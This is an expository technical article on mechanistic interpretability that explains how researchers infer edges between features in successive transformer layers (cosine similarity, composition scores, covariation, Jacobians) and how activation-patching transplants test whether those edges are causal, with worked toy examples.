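# Testing whether edges between layers in interpretability graphs are causal

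## Layers, features and the graphs drawn between them

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's weights and internal activity produce its outputs. Researchers often present their findings as a graph. Each node represents something inside the network, such as a pattern of activity that appears when a text concerns Texas, and each edge represents one node's influence on another in a later layer. An edge is therefore a causal claim, but researchers can draw one without changing anything in the network, in which case it remains a hypothesis. To test it, they alter the earlier node while the network runs and measure any change in the later one.

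### What passes from layer to layer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes something from it and adds the result. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

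$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and Attn and MLP are the two blocks that make up the layer. The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each block.

The attention block moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) breaks the work of a head into two parts. At a given position, the head first computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one by comparing their vectors. It then multiplies each of those vectors by a fixed matrix and sums the results in proportion to the weights. Unlike the matrix, the weights change with the text.

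The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length *d*. In the original transformer the nonlinear function was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

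Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the stream after any layer equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that any component's output can therefore influence any later component. An edge can run directly from layer 3 to layer 20, for example. This also makes single edges hard to isolate, because layer 3's output enters the blocks at layers 4 to 19 as well, and whatever they compute from it also reaches layer 20.

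### Directions, subspaces and features

The residual stream activation $h$ at one position is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector $v$ of length one, and the product $v^{\top}h$ measures how far $h$ extends along it. Several directions together span a subspace. If the columns of a matrix $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then $PP^{\top}h$ is the part of the activation that lies in the subspace, and $h - PP^{\top}h$ is the rest. An experimenter can use this split to change one part of the activation and leave the other unchanged.

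According to Barez and colleagues, no operation on the residual stream singles out its *d* coordinates, so a piece of information may lie along any direction, not just along a single coordinate. Neurons inside an MLP block are more natural units, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

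A feature here is a direction in activation space together with a coefficient that gives its strength on a particular input. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, with nearly all the coefficients $\alpha_i$ at zero. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe how a measurement along one direction then also picks up any overlapping feature that is active. Pushing an activation along one feature's direction likewise shifts the readings for overlapping features. The linear picture is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues cite features that spread over several interacting subspaces, which is a reason to allow a whole subspace as a node.

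Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained network in advance, so researchers estimate them, most often with a small separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of coefficients $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$, where $D$ is the decoder. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which its coefficient is high. The resulting dictionary of features is not unique, and Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of them.

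A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the *input* of an MLP block and predicts the block's *output*. It also uses a long list of mostly inactive features; the transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 each. Transcoders are useful for drawing edges because they replace the block's nonlinear neurons, which lie between sparse autoencoder features in successive layers. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

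This convenience has a drawback, which Olah (2025) explains in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. A transcoder imitates a computation, so it may get the right result in a way the network does not, whereas a sparse autoencoder only has to describe what an activation contains. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes absolute values, and they found the right solution. When one input made up 5% of the training data, a transcoder also developed a feature devoted to that input, although the absolute-value function does not treat it specially.

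### What the nodes and edges stand for

A node can be either a component or a feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes components, which are places where computation happens (such as an attention head or a neuron), from features, which are directions. Some graphs cover a whole ability, such as comparing two numbers, and are based on many prompts. Others describe how the model handled one prompt.

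An attribution graph describes a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build it from the active features of a cross-layer transcoder, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Each edge runs from one node to another in a later layer, and its weight is the first node's contribution to the second node's input, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. They treat the nodes as suggesting which features matter and the edges as suggesting how. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph and group similar features by hand. As a result, one arrow in a published diagram often represents several edges.

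In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Their graph has an edge from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and edges from the features for Texas and for "capital" towards features that promote the word "Austin". The edges are evidence that the model worked out the state first and then the capital, while also using a shortcut that skips the state.

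Every node in this graph could be right while the edge out of Texas is wrong. The Texas features would be active, as expected in a text about Dallas, but they would have no effect on the answer, which would come entirely from the shortcut. Anyone reading the graph would wrongly conclude that the model had used the Texas step to reach its answer. An engineer who suppressed the Texas features to change the answer would find that it stayed the same. A monitor that tracked those features to predict the model's output would be relying on features that don't affect it.

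*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose weights the researchers set by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. According to the project's longer write-up on the forum LessWrong, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all sixteen possible inputs reproduced every value perfectly but used no second-layer features. Its graph linked the inputs directly to the final answer, although in the actual network the answer depends on the first layer's results, and cutting the link between the layers destroys it. The researchers worry that a tool that leaves out steps in this way cannot distinguish a model that computes intermediate results from one that has memorised answers.

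One commenter on the write-up replied that an unfaithful graph matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers answered that two procedures for multiplying numbers can agree on every input and still be different. The commenter has a point if the goal is only to forecast outputs, but anyone who wants to intervene partway through the computation needs a faithful graph, because the two procedures differ in their intermediate steps.

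Some graphs start from weaker evidence than a transcoder provides. *CircuitSteer* (2026), a method for steering a model's behaviour through several layers, defines an edge as a causal contribution from one feature to another in the next layer, but it draws the edge where the two features are active on the same inputs and have similar directions. Both conditions could hold because some earlier feature drives the pair, even if neither feature contributes to the other.

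### Two runs and one question

The tests need two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Dallas prompt and the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model processes the Dallas sentence in the base run and the Oakland sentence in the donor run. Since only the city differs, any difference between the internal states of the two runs comes from the city. The experimenter then repeats the base run, but overwrites part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from the donor run. This operation is called a transplant or activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, calls the base prompt the "target" and the donor prompt the "source".

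Lindsey and colleagues similarly suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas run and switched on the California features they had found in the Oakland run, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model's representation of the state affects its answer, but much weaker evidence about any particular edge, because the answer reflects the combined effect of every route from the state features to the output.

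To test a single edge, researchers change only the upstream node and check whether the downstream node changes by the amount the edge predicts. Suppose a feature promoting "Austin" receives a total input of 5, and the graph attributes 3 of this to a Texas feature. Removing the Texas feature should then reduce the input to 2. A fall to 4.5 would mean that the Texas feature has some influence but the graph badly overstates it, and no fall at all would mean that the edge is false, at least on this prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests its own graphs similarly, by pushing the activation along the source feature's direction and comparing the change in the target feature's input with the edge weight. Changing only the upstream node is difficult because other parts of the network also respond to the change.

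Whether a node has the right label is a separate question from whether its edges are causal. The label is a researcher's summary of some texts, and Shi and colleagues warn that a network need not use a feature just because the feature is easy to describe. They cite sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. How convincing a label is, then, isn't evidence for or against an edge. If the "Texas" feature actually responds to the American South in general, removing it may still lower the input to "Austin" by exactly 3.

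A graph can also reproduce the model's output even if some of its edges are wrong. Researchers usually check the output by disabling everything outside the graph and comparing the answers with the full model's, and they call the degree of agreement faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports over 80% faithfulness on a grammar task with about 100,000 edges between neurons, but this figure measures the edges collectively, so many of them could still be wrong. Agreement on a single input may even be a coincidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes how a graph with ten edges can match the model on one example but behave quite differently on others, and how adding edges can improve the graph overall but spoil the match on that example.

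The score can also mislead researchers choosing between graphs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared graphs of equal size from the same automatic search method and found cases where the graph with the better faithfulness score performed worse on fresh examples. In one group of such cases, choosing the graph with the better score lowered performance by 11.75 percentage points on average.

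Attribution graphs are the clearest example of the gap between matching a model's output and matching its mechanism. The simplified model behind the graph includes error nodes and keeps the attention weights fixed, so it gives exactly the original model's output on the graph's prompt. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the mechanisms could still differ, so they perturb features and compare how the two models respond.

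## How edges are inferred and what each kind predicts

Researchers infer edges from similar feature directions, aligned weight matrices, activations that correlate across prompts, and derivatives of a later layer with respect to an earlier one. The edge weights mean different things, even when the graphs look alike. A derivative predicts how much the downstream node will change for a small change upstream. A cosine or correlation has no such units, so it can predict at most that there will be some effect, and that prediction can also be wrong.

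### Similar directions

The residual stream has the same *d* coordinates at every layer, so researchers can compare a feature direction $v$ at one layer with a direction $v'$ at the next. For vectors of length one, the cosine of the angle between them is $v^{\top}v'$, which equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers can calculate it from the decoder weights of two sparse autoencoders, without using any text.

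Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, build whole graphs this way for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They start from a feature in the residual stream after some layer and look for its origin in three places: the residual stream before that layer (R), the output of the attention block (A) and the output of the MLP block (M). Each place has its own sparse autoencoder. If $f$ is the direction of the starting feature and the columns of $D^{(P)}$ are the feature directions at place $P$, the score for that place is

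$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f^{\top} D^{(P)}_{:,k}$$

and the edge goes to the feature that attains the maximum. A high $s^{(R)}$ with low scores elsewhere suggests that the layer passed an existing feature along. A low $s^{(R)}$ with a high $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ suggests that a block created the feature. When $s^{(R)}$ and a block's score are both high, they infer that the block modified something already there. Repeating the search layer by layer gives a "flow graph".

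One of Laptev and colleagues' graphs follows a feature for particle physics from layer 24 back to the first layer. At layer 7, the best match in the MLP output, a feature for datasets and measurements, scores 0.82, while the best match in the preceding residual stream, a feature for dark matter, scores 0.3. They interpret this as a modified feature. It would count as new if the cut-off for $s^{(R)}$ were slightly higher, and the cut-offs differ from layer to layer.

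A high cosine between two features predicts that they will tend to be active together. Laptev and colleagues checked this on general web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, and the scores differed clearly depending on which of the matched features were active, though most often none were. The cosine does not measure the size of an effect, and the search cannot find a cause that points in a different direction from its result, as is the case for most of what one would want to call computation. Removing the best match switches off the starting feature more often than removing one of the five best at random, but Laptev and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses other causes, such as information that attention brings in from other positions.

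### A layer on which the cosine fails twice

Consider a residual stream with two perpendicular directions, $v$ and $u$. Before the layer, the activation is $a\,v + c\,u$. The layer contains one attention head that attends only to its own position, and its fixed matrix makes it write $(c-a)\,v$. After the layer, the activation is

$$a\,v + c\,u + (c-a)\,v = c\,v + c\,u.$$

The head has erased the old value along $v$ and replaced it with a copy of the value along $u$.

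Suppose that an earlier layer sets both $a$ and $c$ to 3 in French text and to 0 in English text. The upstream feature, with value $a$, and the downstream feature, with value $c$, both point along $v$, so their cosine is exactly 1. They are active on the same texts with the same strength, and a sensible researcher would label both "French". If we run the model on a French sentence and copy in only the value of $a$ from an English one, the downstream feature stays at 3 because $c$ hasn't changed. The upstream feature therefore has no effect on the downstream one, and the downstream feature can't affect the upstream one because it comes later. *CircuitSteer* relies on similar directions and shared activity, so it would draw a false edge here.

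The upstream feature along $u$ has a cosine of 0 with the downstream feature, so a graph based on cosines omits the edge between them. But copying in only the value of $c$ from the English sentence lowers the downstream feature from 3 to 0, so the upstream feature accounts for all of the downstream feature's activation.

### Weights that fit together

Another approach is to compare the directions that one component writes with the directions that a later component reads. The usual measure for attention heads is the composition score, which dates from 2021:

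$$C = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F}$$

When activations are column vectors, $W_2$ belongs to the earlier head and writes to the residual stream, and $W_1$ belongs to the later head and reads from it. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If everything $W_2$ writes is perpendicular to everything $W_1$ reads, the product $W_1W_2$ and the score are both zero.

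A later head can read an earlier head's output in three ways, so each pair of heads has three scores. The earlier head may affect the later head's values (the information it moves), its queries (computed at the current position to select what to attend to) or its keys (computed at other positions and compared with the query). Researchers call these V-, Q- and K-composition.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested the score on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, using pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. The signal appeared when they used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In a head that stops the model repeating a name, one component's score with the later head it influences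 was five standard deviations above the first head's average. Deleting the highest-scoring component from a head of this type usually reduced the later head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%. An interaction can evidently run through only one or two dimensions and so disappear in a score that averages over all 64.

What counts as a high score also depends on what chance would produce. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends the score to every pair of components, including neurons and the matrices that handle input and output tokens, and derives the chance level exactly. The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines,

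$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's on its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two. The squared cosines between a random direction and *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each has an expected value of $1/d$. The weights in the average also add up to 1, so the expected value of $C^2$ is $1/d$ as well, whatever the shapes of the matrices. In GPT-2 small, *d* is 768, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

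In the seven models that Wang mapped, 70 to 89% of head pairs, averaged over the three kinds of composition, scored more than two standard deviations from chance, many of them below it. For V-composition in GPT-2 small, 25% of pairs scored above chance by that margin and 65% below, so most heads write where later heads' values do not read. Before training, only 2 to 3% of pairs fell outside the same limits on either side.

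Beating chance is therefore a poor criterion for an edge, since it would connect nearly half of all head pairs in GPT-2 small. Wang instead compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind, separated by the same number of layers, and keeps only those that still stand out. This leaves 1,051 edges out of 28,512 candidates. The graph recovers a known connection between a head in layer 4 and the induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen before. The layer 4 head ranks first for K-composition with every induction head.

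For two neurons, $C$ reduces to the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. This is a better comparison than Laptev and colleagues' cosine, which compares two written directions and ignores what the downstream feature responds to. Neuron pairs with a $C$ of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, against 0.03 for random pairs. However, Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". Even when two heads match perfectly, the first may have no effect on the second in a given sentence, because the first writes nothing relevant or the second attends elsewhere.

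The same calculation works for learned features. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) multiply the encoder matrix of one layer by the decoder matrix of the layer before, so that each entry measures how strongly a downstream feature reads what an upstream feature writes. They train each decoder to predict the next layer's activation, so the matrix already includes an approximation of what the layer does. They too call this potential coupling, because it leaves out the biases and the rule that selects active features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder's decoder instead reconstructs its own layer's activation, and the same product then fails on the two-direction layer above. If the downstream encoder reads along $v$, the entry for the upstream feature along $v$ is 1, because the calculation omits the head that erases it.

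### Covariation across prompts

Edges based on correlations reflect how the model behaves on real inputs. The simplest method correlates the activity of two nodes over many prompts. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, instead correlate the results of interventions, but this is further from a causal test than it sounds.

Their nodes are residual stream activations in GPT-2 small, one for each combination of layer and token position. For each prompt $i$ they copy node $u$ from a donor run into a base run and record $E_u^{(i)}$, the change in the logit of the correct answer (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). They also define $E_{u,v}^{(i)}$, the change when they copy both $u$ and a later node $v$. From these they construct two contrasting edge weights:

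$$w_{\text{co-influence}}(u \to v) = \operatorname{corr}_i\big(E_u^{(i)},\, E_v^{(i)}\big)$$

$$w_{\text{direct influence}}(u \to v) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[E_{u,v}^{(i)} - E_u^{(i)}\big]$$

Co-influence is high if the prompts on which $u$ matters most are also those on which $v$ matters most. Each $E$ is a genuine causal effect, but it is an effect on the answer, and nothing in the formula measures what $u$ does to $v$. Two nodes on separate routes to the answer will correlate if both routes work better on some prompts than on others. A third weight, partial correlation, reduces this problem by removing whatever the other nodes can account for linearly:

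$$w_{\text{partial}}(u \to v) = -\frac{(\Sigma^{-1})_{uv}}{\sqrt{(\Sigma^{-1})_{uu}\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{vv}}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the effects. The correction can't remove a common cause that is missing from the nodes or that acts nonlinearly.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri's direct influence, $E_{u,v} - E_u$, measures what $v$ contributes beyond $u$. They intend it to measure mediation, meaning how much of $u$'s effect on the answer passes through $v$, and they interpret a large positive value as a sign of it. However, the weight can be zero when mediation is complete and large when there is none. Suppose that $u$ affects the answer only through $v$, and that copying $u$ raises the logit by 4. Copying $u$ already gives $v$ its donor value, so copying $v$ as well adds nothing, and the weight is $4 - 4 = 0$. If $u$ and $v$ are instead unconnected, with separate effects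 of 1 and 4, the weight is $5 - 1 = 4$. To measure mediation, an experimenter would have to copy $u$ while holding $v$ at its base-run value and see how much of the effect disappears.

Measuring direct influence takes a separate run for every pair of nodes, so only 50 edges in each group were tested. Copying $u$ changed the activation at $v$ more for the most correlated edges (an average score of 0.37) than for random edges (0.12) or the least correlated ones (0.10). This comparison tests the edges themselves, and it supports using correlation to find candidates. But 29 of the 50 random edges also had a statistically significant influence, as one might expect in a residual stream where later activations contain earlier ones. The mediation score in this test, which measures how much $u$ adds once $v$ has its donor value, was no higher for the most correlated edges (0.018) than for random ones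 (0.073, with a very wide spread). Since this score is also zero under complete mediation, it is weak evidence either way.

### Derivatives

A derivative is a direct answer to the question of how much the downstream node changes when the upstream node does. Let $D$ be the upstream decoder matrix, with one feature direction per column, and let $E$ be the downstream encoder matrix, with one row per feature. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of whatever lies between them, the matrix that contains the derivative of each coordinate of the later activation with respect to each coordinate of the earlier one. The weight of the edge from upstream feature $i$ to downstream feature $j$ is

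$$w_{ji} = (E\,J\,D)_{ji} = e_j^{\top} J\, d_i.$$

The product is easiest to follow from right to left. Raising the coefficient of feature $i$ by one unit changes the earlier activation by $d_i$. Multiplying by $J$ gives the resulting change in the later activation, and taking the dot product with the encoder row $e_j$ gives the change in the input to feature $j$. If the coefficient of feature $i$ changes by $\Delta z_i$, the input to feature $j$ should therefore change by about $w_{ji}\,\Delta z_i$. For example, with a weight of 0.6, switching off a "Texas" feature whose coefficient is 5 should lower the input to an "Austin" feature by 3.

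The formula also shows what the cheaper methods leave out. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so $J = I + J_{\text{blocks}}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_{\text{blocks}}$ is the Jacobian of the attention and MLP blocks together. Therefore

$$E\,J\,D = E\,D + E\,J_{\text{blocks}}\,D.$$

The first term can be calculated from the weights of the two autoencoders, but it covers only what the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The cosine method also replaces the downstream encoder with the downstream decoder. In the two-direction example, the two terms for the upstream feature along $v$ are 1 and −1, which sum to the correct answer, 0. For the feature along $u$, they are 0 and 1.

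These weights depend on the prompt, because $J$ does. They are slopes at a single point, so they are exact only for very small changes, but switching a feature off is a large change. They also predict the *input* to the downstream feature, which may stay below the feature's activation threshold. If several layers separate the two features, $J$ includes every route through those layers while $E\,D$ includes only the direct one, so an experiment that tests one does not test the other. Attribution graphs hold the attention weights fixed and multiply the slope by the upstream feature's coefficient to get that feature's contribution.

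### Choosing nodes so that few edges remain

With thousands of features in each layer, nearly every entry of $E\,J\,D$ is nonzero. Several groups have therefore tried to choose features that make most entries negligible.

In an early attempt, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for a set of directions no larger than the number of dimensions. They first discarded directions along which activations hardly vary. They then rotated the rest to line up with the singular vectors of the Jacobian to the next layer. For one input, the singular vectors pair each upstream direction with a single downstream direction. The Jacobian differs between inputs, though, so they stacked the Jacobians for the whole dataset and used the singular vectors of the stack as a compromise. Their edge weights are integrated gradients:

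$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z=\alpha f(x)} d\alpha$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of upstream features on input $x$, and $F_i$ gives downstream feature $i$ as a function of those features. The formula averages the slope of $F_i$ as the upstream features grow from zero to their actual values, instead of taking the slope at one point. To get one weight per edge, Bushnaq and colleagues took the root mean square over the data, which discards the sign. An edge that raises the downstream feature on half the inputs and lowers it on the other half therefore looks as strong as one that always raises it.

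They tested the graphs by removing edges one at a time or in groups. To cut the edge from $j$ to $i$, they computed the next layer with feature $j$ set to zero and took only the value of feature $i$ from the result. They took the values of all the other features from a normal computation of the layer, then ran the rest of the network on the combination. Starting with the smallest edges, they removed as many as they could without hurting performance. In a small image classifier, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, fewer than with principal components. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95% of edges before the loss rose by 0.1, whether they used the new directions or principal components. The new directions were barely better and no easier to interpret. They concluded that the method in that form did not work for language models.

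Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, returned to large dictionaries and made sparse edges part of the training. They trained two sparse autoencoders together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP block and one on its output $y$, to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert.$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction errors (up to a constant factor). In the third, $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$, which is an entry of $E\,J\,D$ for the MLP block alone. Each autoencoder allows only $k = 32$ active features per token, so at most 1,024 derivatives need to be considered for each token. With a suitable $\lambda$, the number of large derivatives fell sharply while reconstruction became only slightly worse. The derivatives were also much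 sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the sparsity partly reflects what the model has learned.

Farnik and colleagues also checked whether the derivatives stay accurate for large changes. They lowered an input feature's coefficient by 1, when the median coefficient was 2.5, and in 97.7% of 10 million pairs the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. Many of these successes are presumably correct predictions of almost no change, because training pushes most derivatives towards zero. The test also covered only a single MLP block, without attention or later layers.

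Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, found a more modest benefit from Jacobian sparse autoencoders when they cut the edges. They ranked edges by integrated gradients in a tiny four-layer transformer, removed them progressively and measured how much the output changed. The Jacobian autoencoders did 8.54% better than standard ones over all the MLP blocks combined, but were better only in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. *SCALAR* also proposes a design in which each layer's autoencoder reuses the features of earlier layers, and reports an improvement of about 60%. That figure is relative to the number of possible edges, which the design increases. On the absolute measure, the design did worse than standard autoencoders in three of the four MLP blocks tested.

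*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) proposes using whole subspaces as nodes. Its reasoning is that features which never occur together can share a subspace. For instance, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "a", so one subspace can hold the identity of the previous word, much like a variable in a program. Without using labels, the method rotates the activation space and divides it into perpendicular subspaces so that, within each one, every activation has another close by. The paper suggests using the model's weights to work out which subspaces each attention head reads from and writes to, and linking subspaces across layers on that basis. Since neither the subspaces nor the weights depend on the prompt, the resulting graph would apply to all prompts.

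If the columns of $P$ span an upstream subspace and those of $Q$ span a downstream one, the counterpart of $w_{ji}$ is a small matrix, $Q^{\top}JP$, which describes how each downstream direction responds to changes along each upstream direction. Unlike a graph built from weights alone, this matrix depends on the prompt.

Huang and Hahn tested the nodes of such a graph. In GPT-2 small, they copied the activations in one subspace at a time from a prompt that differed in a single piece of information, such as the previous word, and measured how concentrated the effect was in one subspace. The score is 0 when all subspaces contribute equally and near 1 when a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. Their subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.21 for random ones and 0.56 for the best alternative. These results support the idea that the subspaces store particular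 information, but the links between them are still only proposed.

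## Transplanting a representation and reading the next layer

A transplant replaces the upstream node's value with its value from a run on another prompt, then measures the downstream response that the edge weight predicts. Because the new value comes from a real run, it is one the model produces in normal use.

### The procedure

Let the columns of $P$ span the upstream subspace, and let $g$ be the downstream node, which the next layer computes from the state $h$.

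1. Run the model on the donor prompt and record the state $h_d$ at the chosen layer and token position.
2. Run the model on the base prompt and record the state $h_b$ at the same place, along with $g(h_b)$.
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace $h_b$ with
$$h^{*} = h_b + PP^{\top}(h_d - h_b).$$
4. Let the next layer run on $h^{*}$ and record $g(h^{*})$.
5. Compare the measured effect, $g(h^{*}) - g(h_b)$, with the effect that the edge predicts.

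The new state matches the donor state $h_d$ inside the subspace and the base state $h_b$ outside it. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) write the same operation as $PP^{\top}h_d + (I - PP^{\top})h_b$, where $PP^{\top}$ projects onto the subspace. All other token positions keep their base values, so the attention block still receives the base prompt's states there.

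The predicted effect is $w_{ji}\,\Delta z_i$ for a single feature and $Q^{\top}JPP^{\top}(h_d - h_b)$ for a downstream subspace spanned by the columns of $Q$.

If $P$ spans the whole space, $h^{*}$ equals $h_d$ and the whole state is transplanted. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tried this on two small Gemma models that wrap JSON in code-block marks. They copied in the residual stream at layers 20 to 25 from a run that had produced clean JSON, and the marks disappeared in all ten trials. The state at those layers evidently controls the formatting, but the experiment doesn't identify which part of the state matters or which later nodes respond to it. Muratore and Mathis consider whole-state replacement a crude baseline because one residual stream carries many variables at once.

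Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that some papers also use "activation patching" for setting activations to zero or editing them arbitrarily. They reserve "interchange intervention" for copying values from another run. An arbitrary edit can change the output by pushing the state along a direction that never varies between prompts, but that direction can't explain how the model tells one prompt from another. A transplant along it would do nothing, because the base and donor values are the same.

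### A layer small enough to check by hand

Suppose the state has three coordinates and the next layer computes

$$g_1 = 2h_1, \qquad g_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 1.5).$$

The base state is (1, 0, 0) and the donor state is (3, 1, 0). The edge from $h_1$ to $g_1$ has weight 2, and $h_1$ is 2 higher in the donor, so the predicted effect is 4. Transplanting $h_1$ gives the state (3, 0, 0), and $g_1$ rises from 2 to 6, as predicted. Transplanting along a random direction would also raise $g_1$, by 4/3 on average, because a random direction usually overlaps with $h_1$.

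Transplanting $h_3$ changes nothing because $h_3$ is 0 in both runs. The result is therefore consistent with a graph that has no edges out of $h_3$, but it isn't evidence for one. A donor run with $h_3 = 5$ would test for those edges, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ would still not change.

Transplanting $h_2$ also changes nothing, but this time because it raises $h_2$ only from 0 to 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5, so $g_2$ stays at 0. A donor with $h_2 = 4$ would raise $g_2$ to 2.5. The derivative at the base state is 0 and predicts no change for either donor, which is wrong for the second. A null result therefore refutes an edge only for the pair of prompts that produced it.

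Partial transplants can locate such a threshold. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) move a component's output a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its base value to its donor value. If $h_2$ had a donor value of 4, $g_2$ would start to rise at $\alpha = 0.375$. Real features often cross thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that zeroing one upstream feature changed which downstream features were active in 74 to 89% of cases on five public pairs of autoencoders.

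### Reading, writing and clamping

Three different tests of an edge are called transplants. In a *read test*, the procedure described above, the experimenter changes the upstream part, lets the next layer recompute, and reads the downstream node. In a *write test*, the experimenter leaves the upstream part alone and writes the value that the edge predicts into the downstream node. Later computation should then behave as if the upstream part had changed. In a *clamp test*, the experimenter transplants the upstream part but holds the downstream node at its base value. If the edge carries the upstream part's effect on later computation, that effect should disappear.

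To compare them, suppose the small model also has an output $y$. The table shows the results under three rules for computing $y$.

| Run | $h_1$ | $g_1$ | $y = g_1$ | $y = h_1 + g_1$ | $y = h_1 g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Read test: transplant $h_1$, recompute $g_1$ | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Write test: write 6 into $g_1$ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Clamp test: transplant $h_1$, hold $g_1$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

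The read test gives the same result under all three rules because it stops at $g_1$. If $g_1$ doesn't respond, the test refutes the edge, and if $g_1$ responds by the wrong amount, it refutes the edge weight. The test can't show that anything later in the model uses $g_1$.

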